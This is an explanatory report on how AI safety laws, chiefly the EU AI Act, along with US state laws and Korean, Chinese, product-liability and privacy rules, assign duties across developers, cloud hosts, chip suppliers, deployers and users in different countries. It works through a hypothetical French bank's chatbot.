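# Whose safety rules bind a deployed AI model when its developer, cloud host, chips, data and users are in different countries

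## Who stands between a model and its user, and what does it mean for a rule to bind them?

A deployed AI model is a trained model that people outside the company that built it can use, whether in a chat window or inside another firm's software. A developer trains the model, a cloud host runs the servers, a chip supplier sells the processors in them, and often another business, such as a bank or hospital, builds the model into a service for its own customers. Each of these parties, or layers, can be in a different country, and so can the data that passes between them. A government that wants to make such a model safer therefore has to ask which parties its rules reach and whether those parties can do what the rules require.

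In June 2026 the US government blocked access to Claude Fable 5, a model from the US developer Anthropic. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the main reaction abroad was worry about an American "kill switch".

Once a model is in use, regulators can demand that the companies behind it report when something goes wrong, change the model or its safeguards (the filters and monitoring that limit misuse), or shut it down. A company that can easily do one of these may be unable to do another.

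A hypothetical French bank offers its customers a chatbot, and some of those customers live in Brazil. The chatbot uses a US developer's model, which runs on US-designed chips in a US cloud company's servers in Ireland. If the chatbot starts causing harm, who has to report the harm, who has to fix the chatbot, who can switch it off, and on which government's orders?

### From the screen to the chips

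Suppose a customer in São Paulo asks the chatbot why a payment failed. The customer sees a chat window and an answer, and can do little to change or stop the chatbot beyond rewording the question, complaining, or leaving.

The question goes first to the bank's own software, which adds instructions ("answer only questions about accounts") and perhaps some account data, and sends the whole bundle on. The EU's AI Act calls the bank the deployer. The bank sees the conversation and also what came of it, such as a blocked card or missing money. It can rewrite its instructions, add filters, switch to another model or take the chatbot offline. What it mostly lacks is knowledge of the model. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a split here: developers know their models' limitations and known failure modes but not how customers will use them, while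 a business such as the bank knows the use and may be ignorant of the failure modes. (They call the bank a professional user, and keep the word "deployer" for a firm in between that adapts the model to a particular job.)

Next the request reaches the cloud host's servers in Ireland. On Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud company AWS sells access to other companies' models, AWS runs classifiers on inputs and outputs. If a customer does not answer AWS's questions about a suspected violation, or will not comply with the terms, AWS may suspend the customer's access, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. So the host can inspect traffic, change the filters around the model, and cut off one customer or all of them, but a corrected version of the model has to come from the developer.

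The servers then run the request through the weights, the long list of numbers that training produced. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can retrain the model and release a new version. Whether the developer can also see or stop the São Paulo conversation depends on how it delivers the model.

The chip designer takes no part in the conversation between a model and its user. Nvidia, the US company that dominates the chip market, says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its processors have no remote off switch, though it has an interest in reassuring customers. Nvidia can still learn something about where its chips are, since it will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify their location, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). It can also refuse to sell more chips, and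 CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reports that it is expanding its restrictions on foreign sales. Neither power affects a chatbot already running on chips the host owns, at least not quickly.

A straight line from screen to chip is a simplification. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, treat the industry as a network and extract links between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Many of these organisations have several roles. A cloud provider, for example, may also train models and sell applications. The search started from 36 large model developers, so the map is densest around them and thin elsewhere. Still, the overlap in roles suggests that the layers will usually be less separate than they are in the bank's case.

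### Three ways to deliver a model

A developer can run its model itself and let customers send requests over the internet. It can also give a cloud host a copy to run and sell, or hand over the weights, most often by publishing them as an open-weight model that anyone may download.

A developer that runs its own service holds the weights and whatever logs its retention terms allow, even if it doesn't own the servers. With Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, customers log in and pay through AWS, but Anthropic operates the model and processes the prompts and answers. To control where the processing happens, a customer has to set the geography on each request.

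An Amazon Bedrock invoice looks similar, but the service works quite differently. In each of its regions, AWS keeps a separate account for every developer whose models it sells. After a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the software in that account, which the developer cannot access. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers therefore have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and answers.

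The data AWS itself keeps varies by model. For most models there is no human review. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may read them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. A customer who asks for zero retention gets an error message unless it has qualified for an exemption. AWS's *Data retention* sets out this arrangement, which is slightly odd for safety purposes because Anthropic requires that the conversations be open to review, but the reviewer is AWS, which does not pass them on. AWS may share anonymised statistics from its classifiers with developers, which could reveal a trend but not what happened to an individual customer. If Bedrock routes a request to another region for processing, AWS stores the retained text there.

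Microsoft sells OpenAI's models in much the same way. It hosts and filters them, and does not share prompts with OpenAI. When a customer deploys a model in the European Economic Area, the Microsoft employees who review flagged conversations are located there too.

Buying a model through a cloud company does not necessarily put that company in charge of it. Claude is also sold in Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, where it runs in Microsoft's cloud on Nvidia chips and appears on the customer's Microsoft bill. But Microsoft states in its launch announcement that Anthropic operates the model and processes the data. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that this version had no European data zone, and that automatic safeguards could flag content for review by Anthropic's own staff. It also quoted a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, had refused to use Claude through Foundry for this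 reason. The source is a single anonymous Reddit comment, but the bank's worry follows directly from the set-up. Who holds the logs differs between two American cloud companies that sell the same developer's models.

If the French bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the developer sees none of the conversations and cannot recall the copy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on models in use, and found that fifteen already had some commercial technology to support them. But that finding rests on evidence from large commercial providers. Mechanisms that depend on a provider's platform don't work on a customer's own hardware, and a customer who retrains the weights can remove safeguards built into the model. A customer who rents servers is slightly more constrained, because the host can still apply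 controls from outside the model.

| Delivery | Who holds the weights | Who holds the logs | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer, plus the bank's own records | Conversations, within its retention terms |
| Copy that a cloud host runs (Amazon Bedrock) | Developer and host, a copy each | Host, for models that require retention, plus the bank's own records | At most anonymised statistics |
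| Weights that the customer runs | Customer, and anyone else with a copy | Customer | Nothing, unless the customer shares it |

The French bank example assumes the arrangement in the middle row, in which the US cloud company runs its own copy of the model in Ireland. This is a realistic choice for a regulated firm, and it separates the parties more than the other rows do.

### What "control" can mean

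People who ask who controls an AI model tend to run together three things that are worth keeping separate.

A rule works reliably only when one party has a legal duty to follow it, the technical means to do so, and exposure to a government that can compel it, or when the parties that have these between them cooperate. A legal duty exists when a law or contract sets out what a named party must do. Technical means are the logs, the weights or the off switch that the job requires. A party is exposed to a government if that government can fine it, seize its property, withdraw its licence or arrest its managers when it refuses.

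A rule often binds one company while another holds the information needed to comply. Suppose fraudsters learn to talk a bank's chatbot into revealing account details, and the law requires the model's developer to report such incidents. The bank notices the missing money, and the cloud host may keep the conversations for a month, but the developer won't know that anything has happened unless one of them tells it. A regulator could fine the developer for not reporting, but the fine alone would not produce a report on time.

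Reed and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that accountability is coherent only when the same party has both knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. No single company in the chain has both for the whole system, so Reed and colleagues conclude that a regulator who puts every duty on one company makes it answer for things it can neither know about nor prevent. They would keep the regulated business primarily responsible and add duties for its suppliers in proportion to what each contributes and can prevent. Microsoft funded the research, though the conclusion would mean more duties for companies like Microsoft. An obvious objection is that companies that share a duty can blame each other, while a single responsible party at least has a reason to bargain for the information it lacks. Whether it gets that information depends on the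 contracts, and a bank has less leverage over a frontier developer than over most of its suppliers.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

Whether a rule binds depends partly on exposure to a government, and borders complicate that part most. International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them, and the power to make rules extends much further.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two grounds for jurisdiction that matter most for data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. In the bank's case, these principles support several claims that can all be valid at the same time. Ireland can claim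 jurisdiction over the servers and France over the bank. The United States can claim jurisdiction over the developer, the cloud host and the chip designer as its own companies, wherever they operate. Brazil can base a claim on effects on people in Brazil. EU law also covers both France and Ireland.

A country may be unable to enforce a rule that applies abroad. A Brazilian official has no right to walk into a data centre in Ireland and unplug a server, even if Brazilian law clearly forbids what the server is doing. To enforce its rule, Brazil needs either help from the Irish authorities or something within its own reach: a subsidiary, a bank account, a manager on a business trip, or a service it can block at home. Richardson and colleagues write that, for data centres generally, whether a country's claim turns into actual control depends on "enforcement power, company cooperation, and existing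 international agreements".

An unenforceable rule can still affect what companies do. A company that hopes to do business in Brazil may well obey Brazilian law even if no one can force it to. But it will comply only as long as it thinks the market is worth the trouble, so voluntary compliance is a weak basis for an emergency shutdown.

Nationality is a strong ground for jurisdiction because it often comes with the means of enforcement. A US cloud company has its head office, directors and much of its money in the United States, so a US order about a server in Ireland can succeed without a US official going there. Richardson and colleagues examined how common this situation is, using 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI use.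 These figures are rough because the data stop in the third quarter of 2024 and include planned projects, investment stands in for computing power, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. Even if all the unidentified operators were local, US companies would still operate about half of the sample by value.

### Whose computing power is it?

Governments that dislike this position often say they want "compute sovereignty", meaning control over the computing power that AI needs. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), divide it into three levels: how much AI computing power is located in a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. A country can do well on one level and badly on another.

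ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports researchers' count of the public cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres) run by nine US, Chinese and European providers that together hold about 70% of the world market. Of 225 regions, 132 had AI chips: 26 in the United States, 22 in China, 27 in the EU and the rest elsewhere. These 132 regions were in just 33 countries, and nine of those countries had hardware suited only to running models, not to training them. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI chips in data centres operated by a domestic company. Most of the chips, wherever they were, came from Nvidia.

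The count leaves out smaller local providers, so it probably understates some countries' domestic capacity. It also measures capacity rather than legal reach. A country with no AI chips can still fine a bank that operates there. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) cautions that a government should first decide why it wants less dependence, and at which layer, because "control" over one layer can serve different ends.

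For the French bank, only one of the three levels is in the EU. The servers are there, but the company that runs them and the company that designed their chips are both American. Brazil is in a weaker position. It is the only country in South America where the researchers found public cloud AI computing power, but the question from São Paulo is sent to Ireland and answered there.

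## Which company do AI safety laws name, and how far abroad do they reach?

AI safety laws usually assign duties by role, such as training a model, selling it or using it at work. They also require a link between the company in that role and the government's territory, such as an office, a sale, a user, or sometimes just an answer shown to someone there. Of the laws that could apply to the French bank's chatbot, the EU AI Act defines the most roles and has the widest reach.

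### Three ways to come under the EU AI Act

The European Union set the Act's reach in Article 2, which lists the people and companies to which it applies. Three entries matter most across borders:

- **Supply in the EU.** The Act applies to a provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name.
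- **Location in the EU.** It applies to a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, if the deployer is in the EU.
- **Output in the EU.** It applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their AI system is "used in the Union".

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change these three entries, but it changed other parts of Article 2, mostly to fit the Act together with product-safety and privacy laws.

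"Placing on the market" means first supplying a model in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. Under the July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models from the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, a developer can do this by offering the model for download, through a cloud service, through a programming interface, inside a chatbot on a website, or as a copy on the customer's own machines. So the US developer whose model the French bank uses through Amazon Bedrock has placed that model on the EU market, and would have done so even if the servers were in Ohio. Under the guidelines, a company has also placed a model on the market even if it uses the model only internally, provided that the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

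The Act covers the bank more simply, because the bank is in France. Article 2's entry for deployers doesn't depend on where their customers are, so the bank has the same duties when the person typing is in São Paulo. That person is in a weaker position, because Article 2 covers "affected persons" only if they are located in the EU.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a deployer uses a system "under its authority" if it takes responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how people use it. The deployer doesn't necessarily need technical control, so a bank can be using a model under its authority even if it has no way to look inside it.

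### When does output count as "used in the Union"?

The output entry exists to stop companies from avoiding the Act by sending their work abroad. Recital 22, part of the Act's introductory statement of reasons, describes this problem. Suppose a French life insurer sends applicants' files to a contractor in India, which runs them through an AI system and sends back a price for each applicant. No one has placed the system on the EU market, and the contractor using it is outside the EU.

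The insurer may not be a deployer. In an example the Commission gives, a company that commissions an advertisement from an agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer, and the insurer could argue that it is in the same position. The output entry brings both the Indian contractor and the company that built the contractor's system under the Act. Without that entry, if the insurer were not a deployer, people in France could receive AI-made decisions from a system to which none of the Act's requirements applied.

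In that case, the output entry does what its drafters wanted, but its wording reaches much further. *The EU AI Act* (2026), by the London law firm Slaughter and May, points out that a single piece of content made in the United States, India or China and then shared on social media in the EU could bring the original provider under the Act. The provider may have no European customers and no way of knowing where the content went.

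Recital 22 could support a narrower reading of Article 2. The article refers to output that "is used" in the EU, while the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. A court may consider the recital when it interprets the article, but the recital can't override the article, so a provider that relies on the word "intended" could still lose.

The Commission's transparency guidelines take roughly the narrower view. They advise that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not, by itself, bring a foreign provider of a chatbot or content generator under these duties. For foreign deployers, the test is whether they themselves foresee people using the output in the EU.

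Suppose an advertising studio in São Paulo makes a deepfake of a celebrity for a Brazilian client. If a stranger records the advertisement from Brazilian television and uploads it to a European forum, the studio stays outside the Act. If the studio itself posts the deepfake on an open website, it probably falls under the Act, because the Commission counts posting deepfakes "on the globally accessible internet" as directing them at the EU. This is a broad view of what a studio can foresee, since nearly everything on the public internet is accessible from Europe and a studio with only Brazilian clients may not expect a European audience.

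Providers, by contrast, worry about how to prove that a use was unauthorised. Slaughter and May notes that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems suggest that forbidding EU use in the terms of service may not be enough, and nobody has set out what would be. The firm expects providers to combine strict terms with notices to users and, where possible, technical barriers. It also expects some providers to release features in Europe late or not at all.

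The guidelines give limited assurance because they are not binding and cover only the Act's transparency duties. Only the EU's Court of Justice can definitively interpret Article 2. The Commission also leaves open the possibility that national authorities will treat the output itself as non-compliant even when its provider had no duties.

The output entry covers AI systems but not general-purpose models, so the developer of a model that nobody has brought to the EU market does not take on a model provider's duties just because some of the model's output is used in the EU.

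The Act can also affect people it doesn't cover. Anthropic has announced a watermark for text its models generate and applies it worldwide. According to Slaughter and May, the company explicitly linked this to the AI Act, although the lawyers suspect that cost also played a part, since running a different version of a model for each region can take a lot of computing power. A Brazilian company with no European business may therefore receive watermarked text because of a European rule. If serving each region separately became cheaper, this effect could shrink without any change in the law.

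### One chatbot, two providers

The French bank is a deployer, but if it built the chatbot itself, it is also a provider. In an example from the Commission, an organisation that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name is the chatbot's provider. In that case, the US developer is the provider of the model, and the bank is the provider of the system built around it.

This adds little for a chatbot that answers questions about accounts. Since 2 August 2026, the bank has had to design the chatbot so that customers know they are dealing with AI. The heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used to judge whether a person is creditworthy. If the bank let the chatbot decide who gets a loan, it would become the provider of a high-risk system.

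The split also determines which regulator each company deals with. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Under the Omnibus, it also supervises most systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, such as a developer's own chat app. The bank and the US developer are separate companies, so a national authority supervises the bank's chatbot. A fault that involves both the model and the bank's instructions could concern two regulators, one in Brussels and one in France.

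The Act has two more roles for companies that bring in or pass on somebody else's system. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #3* (2024), a guide from the international law firm Freshfields, an importer is a company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name of a company outside the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available in the EU. For example, a software dealer in Lyon that brings in an American recruitment system under its American name is an importer. Freshfields adds that these roles exist only for AI systems. If the dealer resells access to an American model alone, it is not an importer under the Act, even though it may be the only company in the chain with an office in Europe.

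For general-purpose models, the Act relies instead on an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that a foreign provider appoints in writing to act for it. Article 54 requires the provider to appoint one before placing a model on the EU market, and Article 22 has a similar rule for high-risk systems. According to William Fry's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act*, the representative checks that the technical documents exist, gives authorities the information they need to judge compliance, and cooperates when they act on a risk. For high-risk systems, it must keep the documents available for ten years.

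William Fry, an Irish law firm, overstates the effect of the EU's AI Act when it concludes that there is always someone within the EU's jurisdiction who can be held accountable. The provider of a free and open-source model does not have to appoint a representative unless the model is in the "systemic risk" class, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A representative that has reason to think its client is breaking the Act must resign and tell the authorities why, which leaves the regulator without its local contact. And because the representative typically has documents, while the weights and the ability to retrain the model stay abroad, it can answer questions about a dangerous model but can't fix it.

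The Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for representatives, importers and distributors of high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. So in December 2026 the dealer in Lyon fits the definition of an importer, but its duties as one have not begun. The duty to appoint a representative for a general-purpose model has applied since August 2025.

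### How another company can become the provider

Article 25 moves the provider's duties for a high-risk system to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, a contract can divide the duties differently. If the French bank had bought a finished chatbot from a software company and then used it to score loan applicants, the bank would have become its provider.

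Slaughter and May call this the "accidental provider" and consider it something of a legal fiction, because many of a provider's duties require knowledge or control that a user lacks. They also ask whether a user becomes a provider simply by using a system for a new purpose, or only by altering something.

The Omnibus is meant to close part of the gap. The original provider stops being the provider of that system, but it must give its successor technical documentation, an explanation of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. This is close to what Reed and colleagues wanted from suppliers, and the Omnibus adds fines for companies that don't comply.

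However, the duty to help disappears if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious software company can put that sentence in every contract. The bank would then have all the duties of a provider but no right under this rule to the information that would help it comply. The exception is defensible, since a company that has forbidden a use shouldn't have to support it, but it leaves the least help for the riskiest unplanned uses.

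The test is different for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough measure, the Commission treats a change as significant if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

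Suppose the developer trained the model with 6 × 10^25 operations. The threshold for a modifier is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 6 \times 10^{25} = 2 \times 10^{25}$$

If the bank fine-tunes the model on its own customer-service records, it might use around 10^21 operations. That is 1/20,000 of the amount that would make the bank the provider, so the developer remains the provider.

If a modifier does not know how much computing power the developer used and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23. In this example, a modifier without the developer's figure would become a provider at a sixth of the computing power it would take if it knew the figure.

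The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of new training data takes more computing power on a larger model. It accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today, but expects more to later. For most models, a modifier that crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties for such models.

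Computing power is a poor measure of danger, though. Someone who retrains a model to remove its safeguards may need only a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it originally. The underlying question is still whether systemic risk has changed significantly, and the Commission calls the one-third figure "indicative", so it could decide that a dangerous change makes a company a provider even if the change took little computing power. But a company 20,000 times below the published figure has good reason to believe it isn't a provider, and the original developer may not know the modified version exists.

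It can also be unclear who modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the customer supplies the data while the developer keeps the weights. The Commission writes in its guidelines that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. That works reasonably well with two companies, but the guidelines include no example with three, as on Amazon Bedrock, where the customer supplies the data, AWS runs a copy of the model and the developer made the original.

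### A model that its developer kept out of Europe

Developers can try to avoid the Act by keeping their models out of the EU. Tencent has released some of its Hunyuan models under a licence that does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. What happens if a European company uses such a model anyway?

The Commission starts from the position that every general-purpose model used in the EU should meet the Act's requirements. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a software company outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells the product in France. The sale also places the model on the EU market. Normally the developer is still the model's provider, even though it never dealt with anyone in Europe. But if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the use of its model in products for the EU, the software company becomes the model's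 provider.

The software company would then need to describe how the model was trained, summarise the training data and have a policy on copyright. If the model had systemic risk, the company would also have to assess and reduce that risk. But the company did none of the training, and the developer has little reason to help because it told everyone to keep the model out of Europe.

This rule has mixed effects on safety. Without it, nobody would be responsible for the model in the EU, and the risk of becoming a provider should make companies more careful about bringing in a model that its developer won't support there. But the rule shifts responsibility from a company that could retrain the model to one that mostly can't. It also lets a developer avoid a model provider's duties in the EU by including one clear sentence in its licence, at least as the Commission reads the Act.

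A licence term that excludes the EU market does have to be clear. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the EU, but it lets people there use products that contain those models. That is hard to call an exclusion from the EU market, so Meta may well remain the provider when someone else sells such a product there.

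### What about cloud hosts and chip suppliers?

The Act has no role called "cloud host" or "chip supplier", so a company that only rents out servers or only sells processors has none of the duties of a provider or deployer. The Commission's transparency guidelines take a similar approach to hosting services and platforms that merely pass on AI-generated content, but running a model is different from carrying its output. In a closer example from the 2025 guidelines, a developer uploads a model to another company's online repository, and the developer, not the repository, is the provider. By the same reasoning, AWS doesn't become the provider of Claude by selling access to it under Anthropic's name.

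A host can easily acquire a role by doing more than hosting. Amazon is the provider of the Nova models, which it develops and sells. Microsoft is the provider of Copilot, which it sells under its own name, even where the underlying model comes from OpenAI. A host that retrained a customer's model past the one-third threshold could become the provider of the new version. A host whose online shop sells other companies' finished AI systems may be a distributor, or an importer if its European subsidiary is the first to offer a foreign system in the EU.

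The line between a model and a system is blurry, and Slaughter and May complain that there is no good guidance on where one AI system ends and the next begins. When AWS wraps a developer's model in its own filters, it is unclear whether AWS is selling a model or a system. The distinction matters because, if it is selling a system, the Act has roles for AWS that don't exist for a company selling only a model.

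One provision may apply even to a company that only hosts the system. Under Article 25(4), as the Omnibus rewrote it, a company that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for a high-risk system must make a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus makes breaches of this provision punishable by fines. A cloud service that runs a credit-scoring system plausibly fits the quoted words. It seems a stretch to call a chip a component of the AI system, since it is a component of a server. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 25, which might settle what the provision covers.

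Article 25(4) requires the host only to sign a suitable contract, even on the widest reading. The Act gives the host no general duty to report an incident to a regulator, change a model or switch one off, although a host such as AWS can cut off a customer's access.

### Other countries name different companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer must have used that much computing power itself, so a company that lightly modifies someone else's frontier model doesn't qualify. Most of the demanding duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

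The definition doesn't require any link to California, so a developer in Hangzhou fits it as well as one in San Francisco. California's reach depends on general American law. A court needs some connection between the company and the state, and the US Constitution limits how far a state can burden commerce elsewhere. These limits hardly affect the big American developers, many of which have their headquarters in California, but they would matter a lot for a foreign developer whose only link to the state was that Californians had downloaded its open-weight model.

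New York's RAISE Act also regulates developers of frontier models, but the legislature included an explicit link to the state. The version first passed in 2025 applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A model on a server in Ireland that people in Buffalo can use would probably count as deployed in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's, including by adopting the $500 million revenue test. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

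Neither state's law imposes duties on the French bank, or on a cloud host for hosting. California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify certain customers and to be able to shut down the resources those customers were using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and the law California eventually passed does not include these requirements.

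South Korea's AI Basic Act, which also took effect in January 2026, is closer to the European model, with stricter rules for riskier uses. It covers companies that develop AI and companies that use AI in their products or services. The law applies to conduct abroad if that conduct affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so it could cover a French bank with customers in Seoul as well as the US developer. Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local agent if they are large enough. One test of size is an average of a million daily users in Korea.

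China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to anyone who provides a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. The developer of the underlying model is not the main target unless it also runs the service. The measures don't cover companies and research bodies that use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other bodies take "technical measures" against it. In practice this can mean blocking the service, which lets China enforce the rules at its own border without the foreign company's cooperation.

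| Law | Who has the main duties | Link to the territory |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Provider of the model | The model is on the EU market |
| EU AI Act, AI systems | Provider and deployer | Supply in the EU, a deployer located there, or output used there |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | None in the definition |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |
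| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it | Effects on the Korean market or users |
| China, generative AI measures | Provider of a service to the public | The public is in mainland China |

These laws give the customer in São Paulo little direct protection. Brazil has a proposed AI law, bill 2338/2023, which would sort AI uses by risk as the EU's does, but Slaughter and May still listed it as a bill in September 2026. Until Brazil passes such a law, most of the AI-specific duties that protect a Brazilian user of the French chatbot are ones that other governments have placed on the bank and the developer.

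### The US federal government and the states

In 2026 the White House acted on AI through an executive order on 2 June and an accord in September, neither of which is a statute. Slaughter and May describe a voluntary federal framework, new that year, under which providers give the government access to "covered frontier models" before release. A developer that declines to take part doesn't break the law by doing so. The federal government can still compel a company through powers that don't come from a general AI safety law, as the June block on Claude Fable 5 showed.

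Federal law can displace conflicting state law, which is called pre-emption, but this normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation based on one. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 reflects this limit. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but didn't repeal any of them. SB 53 stays binding unless a court strikes it down or a federal law displaces it. A successful challenge would also have consequences abroad, because the state laws put duties on American developers whose models are used all over the world.

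### Who pays if the manufacturer is abroad?

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without having to prove negligence. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer of a defective component can also be liable, so if a hospital's chatbot recommended a dangerous dose because of a fault in the model, an injured patient might have a claim against the model's developer as well as the company that built the chatbot.

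When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. The directive defines a representative broadly, as someone with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. A representative under the AI Act could plausibly fit that definition, and would then risk liability for injuries as well as having to keep documents. If there is neither an importer nor a representative, the claim can go to a "fulfilment service provider". But the directive defines that as a company that provides services such as warehousing, packing and dispatching, which a model running on a remote server doesn't need. As a last resort, a distributor can be liable if it fails to identify a responsible company within a month of being asked.

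The directive would help the French bank's customers less than a hospital's patients, because it covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss on its own. If the chatbot helped a fraudster empty an account, the customer would have to rely on banking law or the contract with the bank.

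## Does keeping data and servers in a country bring a model under that country's rules?

Data residency, a promise or legal requirement that data stay in a stated country or region, affects privacy and which country's police can enter the building where the data is stored, but it has much less effect on AI safety duties. Companies and governments often ask for it, and many expect it to put an AI model under local control.

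Under the EU AI Act, a server's location hardly matters. Suppose a Brazilian retailer rents servers in Dublin to run a chatbot for shoppers in Brazil. The retailer isn't in the EU, supplies nothing there, and has no users there, so it probably has no duties under the Act. The French bank would keep all its duties if it moved its chatbot to servers in Ohio. The Act's computing-power threshold for "systemic risk" doesn't depend on where a model runs either. Ansari points out that it counts only the operations used in training, not those used in inference (running the trained model to get answers).

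Some duties depend on where the data centre is. A data centre needs planning permission, and larger ones in the EU have to report their energy use. These duties are the same whether the servers run an AI model or payroll software.

### Privacy law and transfers abroad

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies in two main situations. It covers an organisation that handles personal data in the context of the activities of an office or other establishment in the EU, wherever the handling takes place. It also covers an organisation with no EU establishment if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The EU's 1995 privacy directive could apply to a foreign company because the company used equipment in the EU, but the GDPR dropped that test.

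The GDPR applies to the French bank because the bank is in France, and it protects the bank's customer in São Paulo too. Brazil's privacy law also applies, since the bank collects the data from someone in Brazil. The Brazilian retailer with servers in Dublin doesn't come under the GDPR just by hiring a European cloud company, according to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities. But the cloud company's European subsidiary has its own duties under the GDPR, such as keeping the data secure.

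Location matters more when personal data leaves the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), because the GDPR allows an organisation to send it out only on certain grounds. The simplest is a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately. Without one, the exporter usually signs standard contract clauses and checks whether the destination country's laws would undermine them. The GDPR also allows narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent.

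Keeping data on a server in Europe doesn't by itself satisfy the EU's transfer rules if people elsewhere read it. If a company in the United States opens a log stored in Ireland, the European Data Protection Board treats that as a transfer. In May 2025 Ireland's privacy authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because TikTok's staff in China could open European users' data remotely and the company hadn't shown that the data had equivalent protection there.

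These rules give European companies a reason to buy regional processing, but they don't require data to stay in Europe. They cover only personal data leaving Europe, so they generally don't stop a US developer from sending a new version of a model to Ireland, or from refusing to send one.

### China requires some data to stay

China's rules are stricter. Its Personal Information Protection Law applies to the handling of personal data inside the country, so a company that processes such data there comes under the law. Operators of critical infrastructure and organisations that handle more than a set volume of personal data must store the personal data they collect in mainland China on servers there.

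Sending data abroad may then require a government security assessment. Under rules from March 2024, critical infrastructure operators need one for any export of personal data. Other organisations need one once they have exported data on more than a million people since the start of the year, or sensitive data on more than 10,000. Smaller exports may need only a standard contract or certification, or nothing at all. The rules also exempt foreign data that a company brings to China for processing and then sends out again, provided the company adds no Chinese personal data or other data the government considers important.

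The Chinese rules also bar a company from giving personal data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without approval from the Chinese authorities. If the bank opened a branch in Shanghai and kept its chatbot's logs there, the branch might not be able to lawfully give them to a French investigator.

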